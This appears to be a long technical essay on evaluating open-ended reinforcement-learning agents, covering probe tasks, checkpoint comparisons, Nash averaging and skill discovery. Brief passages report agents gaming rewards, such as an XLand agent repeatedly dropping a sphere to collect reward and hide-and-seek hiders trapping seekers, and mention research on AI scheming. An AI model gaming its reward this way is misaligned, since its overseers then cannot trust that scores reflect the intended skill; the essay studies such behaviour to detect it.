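The language model in the Craftax experiment can rewrite the game's rules, including what equipment an agent starts with, how much damage a blow does and what unlocks the next floor of the dungeon. Mitsides and colleagues tested every agent on a fixed set of 1,024 ordinary Craftax worlds, which suited their goal of training agents to play the ordinary game well. But if an agent had learned a tactic that works only under altered rules, the test could not have revealed it.

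OMNI-EPIC was limited to one physics simulator, and the Craftax levels all ran on one game engine. Even within these limits, nobody can list everything a program might do, the way a tester could list POET's five settings.

### When a small suite may be enough

If similar tasks call for similar behaviour, one test can represent many, so testers need fewer than 10^50 tasks. Suppose an agent's success rate changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two tasks, and every possible task lies within a distance r of a tested task. Testers can then use the success rates they measured to estimate every other success rate to within L × r.

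Stooke and colleagues found some evidence that XLand is smooth in this way. They made up to 30 small edits to 9-by-9 worlds and measured how the routes through them changed. The change in route lengths stayed within a limit roughly proportional to the change in the terrain. They also proved that a small change to the players' goals only slightly changes the share of situations in which nobody earns reward.

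However, these results describe the tasks, and an agent's success may vary much less smoothly. Removing the only ramp to an upper floor changes a single tile, but an agent that could have walked up must now build a way up. Stooke and colleagues report that a few edits can change a world a lot. Their guarantee about cooperativeness, the share of rewarding situations in which all players earn reward together, also weakens in games where reward is rare. In a game where nobody earns reward in 99% of situations, a small change to one player's goal can change cooperativeness by up to 100 times as much.

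Agents trained for a single game can also perform unevenly. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched systematically through varied situations in a football video game and found weaknesses in agents that were state of the art at the time. A suite of typical matches could easily have missed these weaknesses.

Another argument for small suites is that a few underlying abilities, such as navigation and object handling, may explain most of an agent's scores. Testers could then measure those abilities and predict scores on other tasks. The XLand agent's results offer some support, since it earned at least some reward on every test task that a human could solve. An agent that had learned a separate strategy for each game would be unlikely to do that on games it had never played.

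The walkers in Enhanced POET are evidence against a single underlying ability. Wang and colleagues judge how different two courses are by comparing how the same agents rank on each. In their illustration, a walker that keeps one leg raised comes last on flat ground, where this wastes energy, but first on a course with high stumps. If a single ability determined performance, the agents would rank in the same order on every course, but they tended to specialise in particular courses. This is weaker evidence about XLand, because each walker trained mainly on its own course, while a single XLand agent trained on millions of tasks.

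A small test suite is easier to justify once training has stopped producing surprises. Hughes and colleagues argue that POET must eventually level off, as AdA did after about a month, because its courses can vary in only a limited number of ways. A suite written after that point could stay useful as long as the generator and the agent's network don't change.

A small test suite may be enough to decide which of two agents is more capable overall. Its results are much weaker evidence that an agent lacks some unusual skill, because a few abilities could explain 95% of the variation in scores and that skill could be part of the other 5%. Developers with a limited budget may therefore learn more from a few tasks where a small edit changes the skill required, such as removing a ramp from a world, than from thousands more randomly drawn tasks.

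## Hand-written probe tasks

A probe task is a hand-written task that tests for one particular skill. Stooke and colleagues point out that it can be hard to know what challenge an automatically generated task poses, and therefore what an agent's success on it means. They wrote 42 tasks for XLand by hand and kept them out of training.

### How to write a probe

The designer of a probe task first defines a skill narrowly enough that an agent's behaviour can be evidence against the agent having it. For the XLand world without a ramp, "tool use" is too broad. "Making a way up to a floor that has no ramp" is better because an observer can check whether it happened.

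The designer then builds a situation that training could not produce, or almost never did, because otherwise the agent may repeat something it has practised. The ramp task qualifies because XLand's training worlds always had a way up to raised floors. The probe still uses familiar parts, such as slabs and the freezing gadget. If the objects were new as well, a failure could mean only that the agent did not recognise them.

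The agent's goal in this task is to get near a purple pyramid, which in XLand means at most 1 metre away. An agent might succeed more easily than intended by dragging the pyramid over the edge, knocking it down with a thrown cube, or standing just below it, so the designer has to place the pyramid where none of these works.

Before watching any results, the designer also decides what will count as the skill. The reward only checks whether the agent is near the pyramid, so the designer needs a stricter criterion, such as requiring the agent to set an object against the upper floor and walk up it in at least half of 100 different worlds. Without a criterion, a developer who watches enough recordings can find almost any skill in them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming by AI systems with earlier attempts to teach apes language, argues that the AI studies often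 lack hypotheses and control conditions.

In "Stop Rolling", one of XLand's own probes, a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward while the sphere is neither touching the bottom floor nor in the agent's grip. An agent from the fourth generation of training repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, collecting reward while it fell, which was easier than stopping it from rolling. A fifth-generation agent earned reward by stopping the sphere, which it threw up the slope and pinned against a wall with its body.

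### The results on XLand's tasks

The 42 tasks include versions of familiar games, such as capture the flag and king of the hill, as well as physical puzzles and tests of memory. The final agent averaged 585 points out of a possible 900. It earned some reward on 36 tasks and none on the other six.

A task needs only one rewarded step to be among the 36, and one of them, "Stay Where You Spawn", rewards the agent for standing still. Another, "XRPS Counter Yellow", is a form of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres in which the opponent always goes for the yellow one. The agent stole the yellow sphere and kept it instead of seeking out the purple one, which beats yellow, but the list still records a success.

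Two of the memory tasks work as controls for each other. The agent sees a yellow cube on its left and a black cube on its right, then has to choose a path that takes both out of sight. One task rewards reaching the yellow cube and the other the black cube, so an agent that always turned left would fail one of them. The final agent scored on both, but an agent that chose at random would eventually do so too, so a developer would need to know how often the final agent chose correctly.

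Stooke and colleagues also describe three episodes in detail. In one, the agent could score in any of three ways. It picked up a black pyramid and was looking for a way to carry it to an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. It then switched to putting the pyramid next to the sphere, which would also score.

In the second episode, the ramp task, the agent froze a thrown slab against the upper floor and walked up it. Before throwing anything, the agent moved around the block that held the upper floor. The slab landed in a usable position only about five seconds into the episode.

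It is unclear how often the agents managed to use objects to reach a higher floor. The paper's task list includes a task that requires this, but marks it as never rewarded. The same list marks the easier of two gap-crossing tasks as rewarded, although the text describes agents failing at gaps. Somebody may have swapped the two entries, or the climbing entry may refer to a harder version. There is little doubt that the agents sometimes succeeded, because DeepMind published several clips of them using objects to reach the same pyramid in different ways.

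The third episode is the three-cube puzzle. The black and yellow cubes both had to be near a purple one but not near each other, so a line with purple in the middle solves it. The agent found a correct arrangement by trial and error after about 50 seconds, then left the cubes alone.

Stooke and colleagues call this a very hard exploration problem because correct arrangements make up a tiny share of all the places the cubes could be. That is true when the cubes are scattered over a whole room, but a few reshuffles should be enough once the agent has gathered the other two cubes around the purple one. The black and yellow cubes will be far enough apart about 41% of the time if they are treated as points that fall at random within near range of the purple cube. This does not explain why the agent stopped, since it could not see its reward. A developer could test this by showing the agent the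 same arrangement under a goal it does not satisfy and checking whether the agent goes back to shuffling.

### The failures

The agent never scored on six of the tasks, three of which required it to control where another player went. Two of those three were versions of the same task, leading a follower to a certain floor, and the agent learned the easier version with a little further training. Without that training, it would have had to experiment to discover that the other player was following it, and it did not.

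The agent also failed a task in which it could see a cube but could not go straight to it. It scored on a similar task in which the target was a floor instead of a cube, so the trouble may be more specific than an inability to make detours.

When a chasm separated the agent from its target, the agent fell in and could not get out. No training world contained a place the agent could not escape, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents assume they cannot get trapped. If so, the test ended before it could measure bridge building, since even an agent that builds bridges well will fail if it walks over the edge first. Replacing the chasm with a ditch that has a way out would distinguish poor building from a lack of caution.

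The agent also failed when it had to build several ramps to climb several floors. This failure is evidence about how it managed to build a single ramp.

### Search, habit or luck

Stooke and colleagues suggest two explanations for why the agent threw objects in the ramp task. It may have been looking for a ramp hidden under them, or it may habitually stir things up when it does not know what to do. DeepMind adds that the agents' behaviours often look accidental but occur consistently.

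A little arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose each throw has a 2% chance of leaving a slab in a usable position, and the agent has time for 40 throws. The chance of at least one usable slab is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^40 ≈ 55%.

An agent that throws without a plan, but freezes and climbs a slab that happens to land well, would succeed in more than half of its episodes. With the same 40 throws, it would get two usable slabs only 19% of the time and three less than 5% of the time. The failures on tasks with several ramps are therefore evidence for the habit, but only weak evidence, because those tasks are harder in other ways too. For example, the agent may have had to carry a slab up the first ramp to build the second.

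Control experiments could largely distinguish between the three explanations compared in the table: the agent climbed up by luck, it moved objects around and then recognised a usable ramp, or it set out to build one.

| Control | Luck alone | Stirring, then recognising | Deliberate building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of worlds, each with many random seeds | Success is rare | Success is common, but the number of throws varies widely | Success is common and takes few throws |
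| A baseline that throws, freezes and walks at random | It does about as well as the agent | It does much worse | It does much worse |
| A random thrower with a written rule to freeze and climb any slab that lands well | It does better than the agent | It does about as well | It does worse |
| No freezing gadget | Success stays rare | The agent throws as before but gets up less often | The agent tries to prop the slab so that it stays by itself |
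| Only spheres to throw | The agent throws as before | The agent throws as before | The agent soon stops throwing |

The seeds in the first row set the agent's random choices of action. Changing them is not enough without new worlds, because an XLand world always starts in the same state, so a slab in a lucky spot will be there in every run. The baselines should throw as often as the agent does, or the comparison will only show that more throws produce more ramps.

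If success collapses when the freezing gadget is removed, the agent needed the gadget. This doesn't show that the agent was planning, because an agent that stirs objects around without a plan could need it too. What the agent does with the slab after freezing it is more useful evidence.

None of these controls tests whether the agent was looking for a hidden ramp. To test that, a developer could fill one world with objects large enough to cover a ramp and another with objects that are too small. An agent that is searching should move the large objects, look at the ground underneath and ignore the small ones, whereas an agent with a habit of stirring should throw nearby objects of either size.

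An agent that reaches upper floors in most worlds has the capability, even if the habit turns out to be the right explanation. The explanation matters for predicting when the agent will fail, because a stirrer, unlike a builder, should fail when objects or time are short.

### The same problem with animals

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) contrasts ethologists, who observe animals in their natural surroundings, with comparative psychologists, who design controlled studies to probe what animals can do. Watching recordings of an agent resembles ethology, and writing probe tasks resembles comparative psychology.

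In the late 19th century, George Romanes studied animal minds by imagining what he would do in the animal's place. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for behavioural tests of AI systems, recounts that C. Lloyd Morgan replied with the rule that an animal should not be credited with a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain its behaviour. Under this rule, stirring is preferred to building as the explanation for behaviour in the ramp task until a control rules stirring out.

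The standard warning is Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic because his owner unconsciously gave him cues to the right answers. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, contrast this with a test that made dogs look less able than they were. Researchers hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dogs the empty container. The dogs often failed to find the reward, and early studies concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container itself distracted them, and several other tests now suggest that dogs can track hidden objects.

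Morgan's rule protects only against the first mistake. *Position* notes that the ethologist Frans de Waal warned against treating a lack of evidence as evidence of absence. A developer who wants to know what an agent might do has reason to worry about both mistakes. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) summarises proposals for testing AI that use adversarial controls and varied stimuli to avoid giving a system too much credit, and tests suited to its own senses and limitations to avoid giving it too little.

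### Animal-AI

Animal-AI is a simulated arena in which researchers recreate animal experiments for AI agents. Its testbed has 300 tasks, each with three variants, across ten levels that range from fetching visible food to moving objects to reach it. In one task, the food sits in a tube between two blocks. Pushing one block frees the food, and pushing the other knocks it into a zone that ends the episode.

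*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) supplies random agents and agents with hand-written rules alongside its arena, as baselines for what chance and simple habits can achieve. On a task that involved collecting ten pieces of food, the rule-based agent headed for food it could detect and swerved when it got stuck. Over 100 episodes, its scores did not differ significantly from those of Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement-learning agent that learns a model of its world and had trained on the task for a million steps. Dreamer-v3 may have learned something subtler than those rules, but its scores are not evidence that it did.

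On the full testbed, the two best entries from a 2019 competition did better than the newer agents. These two entries beat children aged 6 to 10 at fetching food and roughly matched them at choosing between rewards. Dreamer would have come 25th of 64 in the competition and the rule-based agent 27th. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, would have come 61st, one place below the random agent. Tasks on causal reasoning, hidden objects and counting were hard for every agent and for the children.

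The rule-based agent also did well on the level where the lights go out, which is meant to test whether an agent can remember the arena. It detected objects with simulated rays instead of a camera, so the darkness presumably didn't affect what it could sense. Whether a task tests memory can therefore depend on an agent's sensors.

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested three language models of the time on 40 of these tasks, which 59 children had already played. The models passed some of the simplest tasks and almost none of the later ones, and the children did far better. But the controls made the test harder for the models, which steered by writing short scripts and saw one picture after each script. A model that made a full turn in one script could pass its target without seeing it.

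More recent models do much better on animal experiments in another format. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine rodent experiments into text maps and did not tell the models the goals. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with about 78.9% for rodents and 38% for a random agent. Opus solved every trial of a maze that requires remembering which arms have already been visited, while the best open-weight model in the study solved 10%.

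The comparison with rodents is loose because Bugaud derived the rodent figures from published experiments that used other procedures and measures. In addition, rats and mice in a water maze have to find a platform they cannot see, but the text version marked the platform with a symbol on the map, and a simple path-finding program that read the map always reached it. Results also depended heavily on the test setup. A smaller model's success rate ranged from 20% to 57% when only settings changed, such as how many past moves it could see and how many it had to plan at once.

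### What probes miss

A probe can only detect a skill that somebody has thought to test for. DeepMind reports that XLand agents also used objects to block lines of sight, yet none of the 42 task descriptions mentions this. Someone probably noticed it while watching the agents do something else. Tests written by AI models may cover a wider range of skills, but still only those the models think of.

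A failed probe is weak evidence that a skill is missing, because every task demands more than the skill it is meant to test. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) makes this point about tests of whether models can reason about what other people believe. Researchers make these tasks trickier to rule out shortcuts, but a model may then fail because of the added complexity. The paper recommends listing these extra demands and testing for them separately. For the tasks with several ramps, a developer could first check that the agent can carry a slab upstairs at all.

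Probes also become less useful once they are public. Mecattaf and colleagues warn that later models may train on test items that are fixed and published. The organisers of the Animal-AI competition kept its tasks secret until the entrants had finished training, then released them. Voudouris and colleagues later trained Dreamer and PPO on one variant of each task before testing them, so those results can't show what an agent does in a situation it has never met.

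Animal-AI can generate new variants of a task with different colours or positions, which will expose an agent that has memorised a route. These variants are less useful for testing a language model that has read how the task works. The published account of the ramp task includes the solution, which still works if the pyramid is a different colour. To test whether a new model would come up with the idea by itself, a developer needs a problem whose solution nobody has published.

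## Comparing training checkpoints and populations of agents

Somebody has to think of a skill before writing a probe task for it, but a developer who compares agents can notice that something has changed without knowing which skill to look for. The developer can compare two checkpoints (copies of one agent saved at different points in training), separate training runs, or agents that play against each other.

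### Six stages of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes a well-known OpenAI experiment in which two teams of agents trained by playing hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps, three to nine boxes and randomly generated walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of the game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Agents received a penalty for straying too far from the arena, but no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

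At first the hiders just ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by dragging boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to a shelter and jump in. About 10 million games later, the hiders began to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building.

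Baker and colleagues had expected this to be the last stage, but after a total of 380 million games, the seekers learned "box surfing". A seeker dragged a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp onto the box and rode it to the shelter. This worked because players could propel themselves without touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grip it and move it along. The hiders responded by locking every box they could before building their shelter.

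By these round figures, about 270 million games passed between ramp defence and box surfing. A developer who saw no new strategy for that long could reasonably have concluded that the agents had none left to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, makes the general point that if a little more training can produce a new capability, tests on earlier checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model.

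### Reward and object statistics

The reward curve does not mark these stages reliably. Because one team's gain is the other's loss, the curve stays flat if both teams improve equally, just as it would if neither had learned anything. The hiders' reward even kept falling after they learned to defend against box surfing, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

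Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved, and how many of each the players had locked by the end of the preparation period and by the end of the game. When the hiders learned to build shelters, they moved and locked many more boxes during preparation. When the seekers learned to use ramps, the ramps moved more in the main part of the game. The number of boxes locked during preparation also rose when the hiders learned surf defence.

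Box surfing, one of the six strategies, only slightly increased how far boxes moved in the main part of the game. Someone who saw only that number could easily have ignored the increase, but a recording of a seeker riding a box is hard to misread. The statistics were also easy to choose because the arena had only two kinds of movable object. Baker and colleagues warn that good statistics will become difficult and costly to design as environments grow. They add that their own were ambiguous, since the distance a box moved does not show where it went.

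### Differences between runs

Which stages agents reached also depended on the training conditions. With walls and fully varied games, agents went through all six. Without walls, they reached only four. When each team also had only one player, they reached only two, and the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. Runs that used a quarter or less of the usual amount of experience for each update never reached ramp defence.

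The agents also behaved unexpectedly in a variant where hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, but the hiders instead used the preparation period to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes.

Even training runs with the same settings can develop differently. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in an 11 by 11 grid, where the cheese was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. A typical run kept one simple policy for a long time, then changed abruptly to a better one. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, taking the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. At one setting,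 only some runs skipped the middle stage.

Elliott and colleagues detected these stages automatically by measuring how close the mouse's policy was to each of several policies they had defined in advance. This method is practical for a grid with 14,520 possible states, but it cannot detect a stage that nobody has defined.

A later checkpoint may also lack a skill that an earlier one had. In one of OpenAI's transfer tests, agents from the first stage of hide-and-seek were much better at keeping count of hidden boxes than agents from any later stage.

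### The same game with pretrained agents

*AgentGarten*, a technical report MirroS published in October 2026, includes a new version of hide-and-seek whose agents use a pretrained foundation model. One hider prepares the arena and then hands over to one seeker. The agents act by writing short Python programs and see only first-person pictures, whereas OpenAI's agents received the positions of visible objects as numbers. After each round of five games, the *AgentGarten* agents review what they did and add lessons to a written playbook for the next round.

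The hiders were building shelters by round 4, after roughly 20 games, and the seekers were using ramps by round 10, after roughly 50. The MirroS team reported no box surfing. They caution against using these counts and OpenAI's millions of games to calculate a ratio of learning speeds, because a pretrained model has already learned what ramps and shelters are for, while OpenAI's agents started from randomly initialized networks.

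If an agent can pick up a strategy within 50 games, a developer has to compare versions far more often. The developer also has to compare the agents' playbooks rather than saved copies of the underlying network, which would look identical because these agents improved through their playbooks. The playbooks are readable, but an agent may learn to do things that it never writes down.

### XLand's thirteen checkpoints

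Stooke and colleagues saved a checkpoint of their final-generation XLand agent every 10 billion steps and played each of the 13 checkpoints against every checkpoint, including itself. The checkpoints had never trained against each other. Each of the 169 pairings played hide and seek and a game called Chicken once in each of 1,000 worlds.

In hide and seek, the agent improved at both roles during training, but at different times. Stooke and colleagues computed the Nash equilibrium, which in this case was a mix of checkpoints for each role. At first, the hider's mix kept moving to the newest checkpoint while the seeker's stayed on the oldest, which suggests that the agent was getting better at hiding but not at seeking. Then the hider's mix stopped moving and the seeker's advanced, and this switch happened several times. A score averaged over both roles would not have shown this pattern.

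In the game with two spheres, agents increasingly avoided conflict but scored about the same against copies of themselves. Pairing checkpoints also showed that the earliest agents did not avoid conflict when they faced later ones, and that they scored less the better trained their opponents were. This evidence is narrower than the hide-and-seek results because all 1,000 episodes for each pairing took place in one world, and the behaviour may depend on its layout.

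Chicken is a standard game theory problem in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. In XLand's version, cooperating is worth 1 whatever the other player does. Trying to dominate is worth 2 against a cooperator and 0 against another player who does the same. Agents tended to dominate very early checkpoints, but as training went on they cooperated more with copies of themselves. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation needs two capable players, so it may be harder with a weak partner. A test with only one co-player would have shown just one of these tendencies.

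The choice was less stark than the pay-offs suggest, because a pay-off of 2 means that there were two different ways to earn XLand's usual one point per step. The results therefore support the claim that the agent's behaviour depended on its partner more strongly than the claim that training made it generally cooperative.

### Pay-off matrices and cycles

A pay-off matrix is a table of how each agent does against every other. Developers often reduce it to one rating per agent, usually with the Elo system from chess. If two agents have ratings r₁ and r₂, Elo predicts that the first beats the second with probability

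P = 1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400)).

Comparing agents by Elo rating assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes a real exception in Go. One version of AlphaGo (A) beat another version (B) 70% of the time, B always beat a program called Zen (C), and Zen beat A 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings.

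Training can produce the same kind of cycle. Suppose a developer saves three checkpoints of one agent and measures how often each row beats each column:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | – | 40% | 80% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 60% | – | 30% |
| Checkpoint 3 | 20% | 70% | – |

Checkpoint 3 loses badly to checkpoint 1, even though checkpoint 2 wins 60% of its games against checkpoint 1 and checkpoint 3 wins 70% against checkpoint 2. Checkpoint 1 can counter whatever checkpoint 3 does to beat checkpoint 2. If the developer played each checkpoint only against the previous one, they would miss this loss and training would seem to be going well.

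Balduzzi and colleagues propose a method called Nash averaging for such cases. It looks for a mix of agents that no other mix can beat on average, and then scores each agent against that mix. If several mixes qualify, it uses the most even one. Balduzzi and colleagues measure each pairing by the logarithm of the odds of winning, but the win rate minus the loss rate makes the arithmetic simpler. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the three checkpoints' shares of the mix. Each checkpoint must break even against it:

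Checkpoint 1: −0.2p₂ + 0.6p₃ = 0

Checkpoint 2: 0.2p₁ − 0.4p₃ = 0

Checkpoint 3: −0.6p₁ + 0.4p₂ = 0

The shares must add up to 1, so p₁ = 1/3, p₂ = 1/2 and p₃ = 1/6. Using log-odds would give 32%, 53% and 15%. All three checkpoints score zero against this mix, so none is best overall. A plain average of win rates would instead put checkpoint 1 first with 60%, and checkpoints 2 and 3 level at 45%.

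Checkpoint 2 made up the whole mix before checkpoint 3 existed, but once checkpoint 3 was added, checkpoint 1 regained a third of it. If checkpoint 3 were only better at the same strategy, it would probably have beaten both older agents and made up the whole mix itself, so its behavior is worth examining.

Each new agent also adds a column to the matrix. If checkpoint 4 does exactly as well as checkpoint 3 against the older agents and wins half its games against checkpoint 3, it is probably a near copy. Nash averaging would then divide checkpoint 3's sixth of the mix between the two, while a plain average would raise checkpoint 1's score from 60% to 67% just because it has another easy opponent. Checkpoints saved during a long plateau are often near copies, so this could happen often. A column unlike any earlier one may indicate a strategy that the other agents lack, for example if checkpoint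 4 still loses to checkpoint 1 but beats checkpoint 3 in 90% of games.

Nash averaging takes the size of a win into account. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), it ranks one expected win of size 10 above seven wins of size 1. This helps with detection because a narrow trick that beats a single opponent by a large margin can stand out.

A small change in win rate can also change the mix suddenly. If checkpoint 1 beat checkpoint 3 in 51% of games instead of 80%, checkpoint 3 would make up about a third of the mix. At 49%, it would make up all of it. Balduzzi and colleagues note that such jumps can occur, and that the method's usefulness depends on which agents and tasks are in the data. If a new skill doesn't affect any opponent, it won't show up in the matrix.

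Cycles can appear even when no agent has learned something new. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that cycles are normal in many games, and that their number depends on how strong the players are. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) describes how to count the three-way cycles that pass through each strategy. This count needs to allow for luck. Among 13 equally good checkpoints there are 286 groups of three, and about a quarter would look like cycles by chance if the developer treated every narrow lead as a real advantage.

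Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to language models in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using a game in which one player chooses a prompt and two others choose models to answer it. In their simulation, models selected for high Elo ratings specialised in the skills the prompts over-represented, while skills stayed more varied when models were selected using ratings based on an equilibrium. A developer who compares model versions by average preference may notice changes in common skills but miss changes in rare ones.

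### A procedure for flagging jumps

A developer can search a series of checkpoints for sudden changes as follows:

1. Save checkpoints at regular intervals and run them all in the same worlds with the same co-players.
2. Record many statistics besides reward, such as which objects the agent moves, holds or locks, and how often it beats each older checkpoint.
3. For each statistic x and checkpoint t, calculate how much its growth changed: J(t) = [x(t+1) − x(t)] − [x(t) − x(t−1)].
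4. Flag any J that is more than three standard errors from zero.
5. Watch recordings from before and after each flag, describe what changed, and write a probe task for it.

The formula comes from research on language models. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) uses it to find when learning accelerates most. Work by Stooke and colleagues illustrates the last step. They compared their fourth- and fifth-generation agents on the same tasks and saw that the older agent hid by moving about erratically, while the newer one often ran up a ramp and kept to the far side of a platform, a tactic that a higher score would not have revealed.

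With 1,000 episodes per checkpoint, the measured rate of a behaviour that occurs about half the time has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. J combines three such rates and has a standard error of 3.9 points, so the procedure flags changes of about 12 points or more.

Some flags will be false alarms. Thirteen checkpoints give 11 values of J for each statistic, so a developer who tracks 100 statistics makes 1,100 comparisons and should expect about three flags by chance. The problem is worse with small samples. In another *AgentGarten* task, an agent driving a wheel loader scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 in four rounds of one episode each, which is too little data to distinguish learning from luck.

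A real change in behaviour may not reflect a new capability. The hiders already knew how to drag and lock boxes when they began to do the same with ramps. The increase in ramp locking may therefore have come from applying an existing skill to a new object.

The procedure can also miss skills that appear between checkpoints. If OpenAI had saved a checkpoint only every 60 million games, the second would have come at 120 million, after the seekers had learned to use ramps and the hiders had learned to lock them away. The seekers would have had little chance to use ramps against those hiders, but testing the same seekers against hiders from the first checkpoint could have revealed the skill.

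Kangaslahti and colleagues argue that a language model goes through many breakthroughs in training, but that averaging all the data into one curve hides most of them. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by how the model's error on each one changed over time, which separated the digit positions. To find the skill of carrying a digit, they also had to split each error curve by the direction in which the network's weights were moving. A network can also change with little visible effect on behaviour. In Elliott and colleagues' last stage, a measure of the network's complexity gradually fell while the mouse behaved much as before.

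A skill that grows steadily may never trigger a flag. Suppose an agent never uses a tactic at checkpoint 1, and the share of episodes in which it does rises by 5 percentage points at each later checkpoint. By checkpoint 13 it uses the tactic in 60% of episodes, yet J has been zero throughout. Comparing each checkpoint with a much older one, as well as with its neighbours, would catch this case if the developer had recorded a statistic that the tactic affects.

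## Unsupervised skill discovery as a way to list what an agent can do

Unsupervised skill discovery is a family of reinforcement-learning methods that train an agent without a task by rewarding it for behaving in ways that an algorithm can tell apart. These methods produce a numbered set of behaviours without anyone having to choose the right statistics to record. The set resembles the list of skills that developers of open-ended agents lack, but it comes from training a new policy, so it doesn't directly show what an existing agent can do.

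### How DIAYN works

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a widely used method called DIAYN. Its training loop has five steps:

1. Draw a label z at random, for example a number from 1 to 4.
2. Give the policy this label along with its observations, and let it act for a whole episode.
3. Have a second network, the classifier, look at each state the agent visits and estimate the probability of each label.
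4. Reward the policy when the classifier gives the true label a high probability.
5. Train the classifier on the visited states and their true labels.

At first the classifier does no better than chance. If the agent happens to go left slightly more often under label 3 than under the other labels, the classifier learns this association, the policy earns reward for going left under label 3, and the difference grows.

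The full objective is to maximise

I(S;Z) + H[A|S] − I(A;Z|S),

where S is the state, A the action and Z the label. I(S;Z) is the mutual information between states and labels, or how much a visited state reveals about the label. H[A|S] is the entropy of the actions, which measures how unpredictable they are in a given state when all the skills are pooled. I(A;Z|S) is how much the action reveals about the label to an observer who already knows the state. DIAYN subtracts this term so that skills have to differ in their effects on the world. For example, if a robot arm grips a cup without moving it, an onlooker can't tell how hard the arm is squeezing, so a tighter grip should not count as a separate skill.

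The same objective can be rearranged as H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z]. H[Z] is highest when all labels are equally likely, which DIAYN ensures by sampling them uniformly. H[Z|S] is low when the label can be inferred from the state. H[A|S,Z] is high when each skill acts as randomly as possible. This randomness pushes the skills apart, because a skill that moves erratically stays recognisable only if it keeps far from the states that other skills visit.

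The training algorithm handles the randomness separately. The reward for each step covers the rest:

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

Here q(z|s) is the probability the classifier assigns to the true label, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. With four labels, p(z) is 1/4. If the classifier can't distinguish the labels, it assigns the true label a probability of 25%, and the reward is zero. At 50% the reward is log 2, or about 0.69, and at 100% it is log 4, or about 1.39, the maximum. If the classifier favors other labels and assigns the true one only 10%, the reward is about −0.92.

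Eysenbach and colleagues worked out the ideal outcome for a square grid on which the agent moves one square at a time. The skills divide the squares equally, and each skill moves the agent around its own share. On a 10 by 10 grid, four skills would have 25 squares each, and ten skills would have ten each. The developer therefore sets the length of the list, and that length is not a measure of how many skills there are to find.

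The method found more interesting behaviour on simulated robots. A two-legged runner called half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. In some standard test environments, one of the skills solved the usual task, although the policy had never been rewarded for it. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but not in a straight line. Treating the list of skills as complete would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the ant could not walk straight.

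### Later versions

A recognisable skill can still have consequences that are hard to predict, which makes it difficult to describe or use. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, addressed this with a method called DADS. It replaces the classifier with a network that predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and the label. The objective is

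I(s′;z|s) = H(s′|s) − H(s′|s,z).

Together, the skills should lead to many different next states, but the next state should be predictable given which skill is running. A network predicts the next state from the current state and the skill's label, and the policy earns a high reward when the network assigns the actual next state a much higher probability under the true label than under randomly drawn labels. Each skill in the list then comes with a forecast of its effects, which a planner can use to combine skills for a new task without further training.

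Another fault is that mutual information does not measure how different two skills are. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two sets of four skills in a grid maze. Each skill in the first set stays on its own square, while each skill in the second divides its time equally between two squares of its own. Mutual information is the entropy of all visited states minus the entropy within each skill, so the first set scores log 4 − 0 and the second scores log 8 − log 2. Both scores equal log 4, although the second set covers twice as much of the maze.

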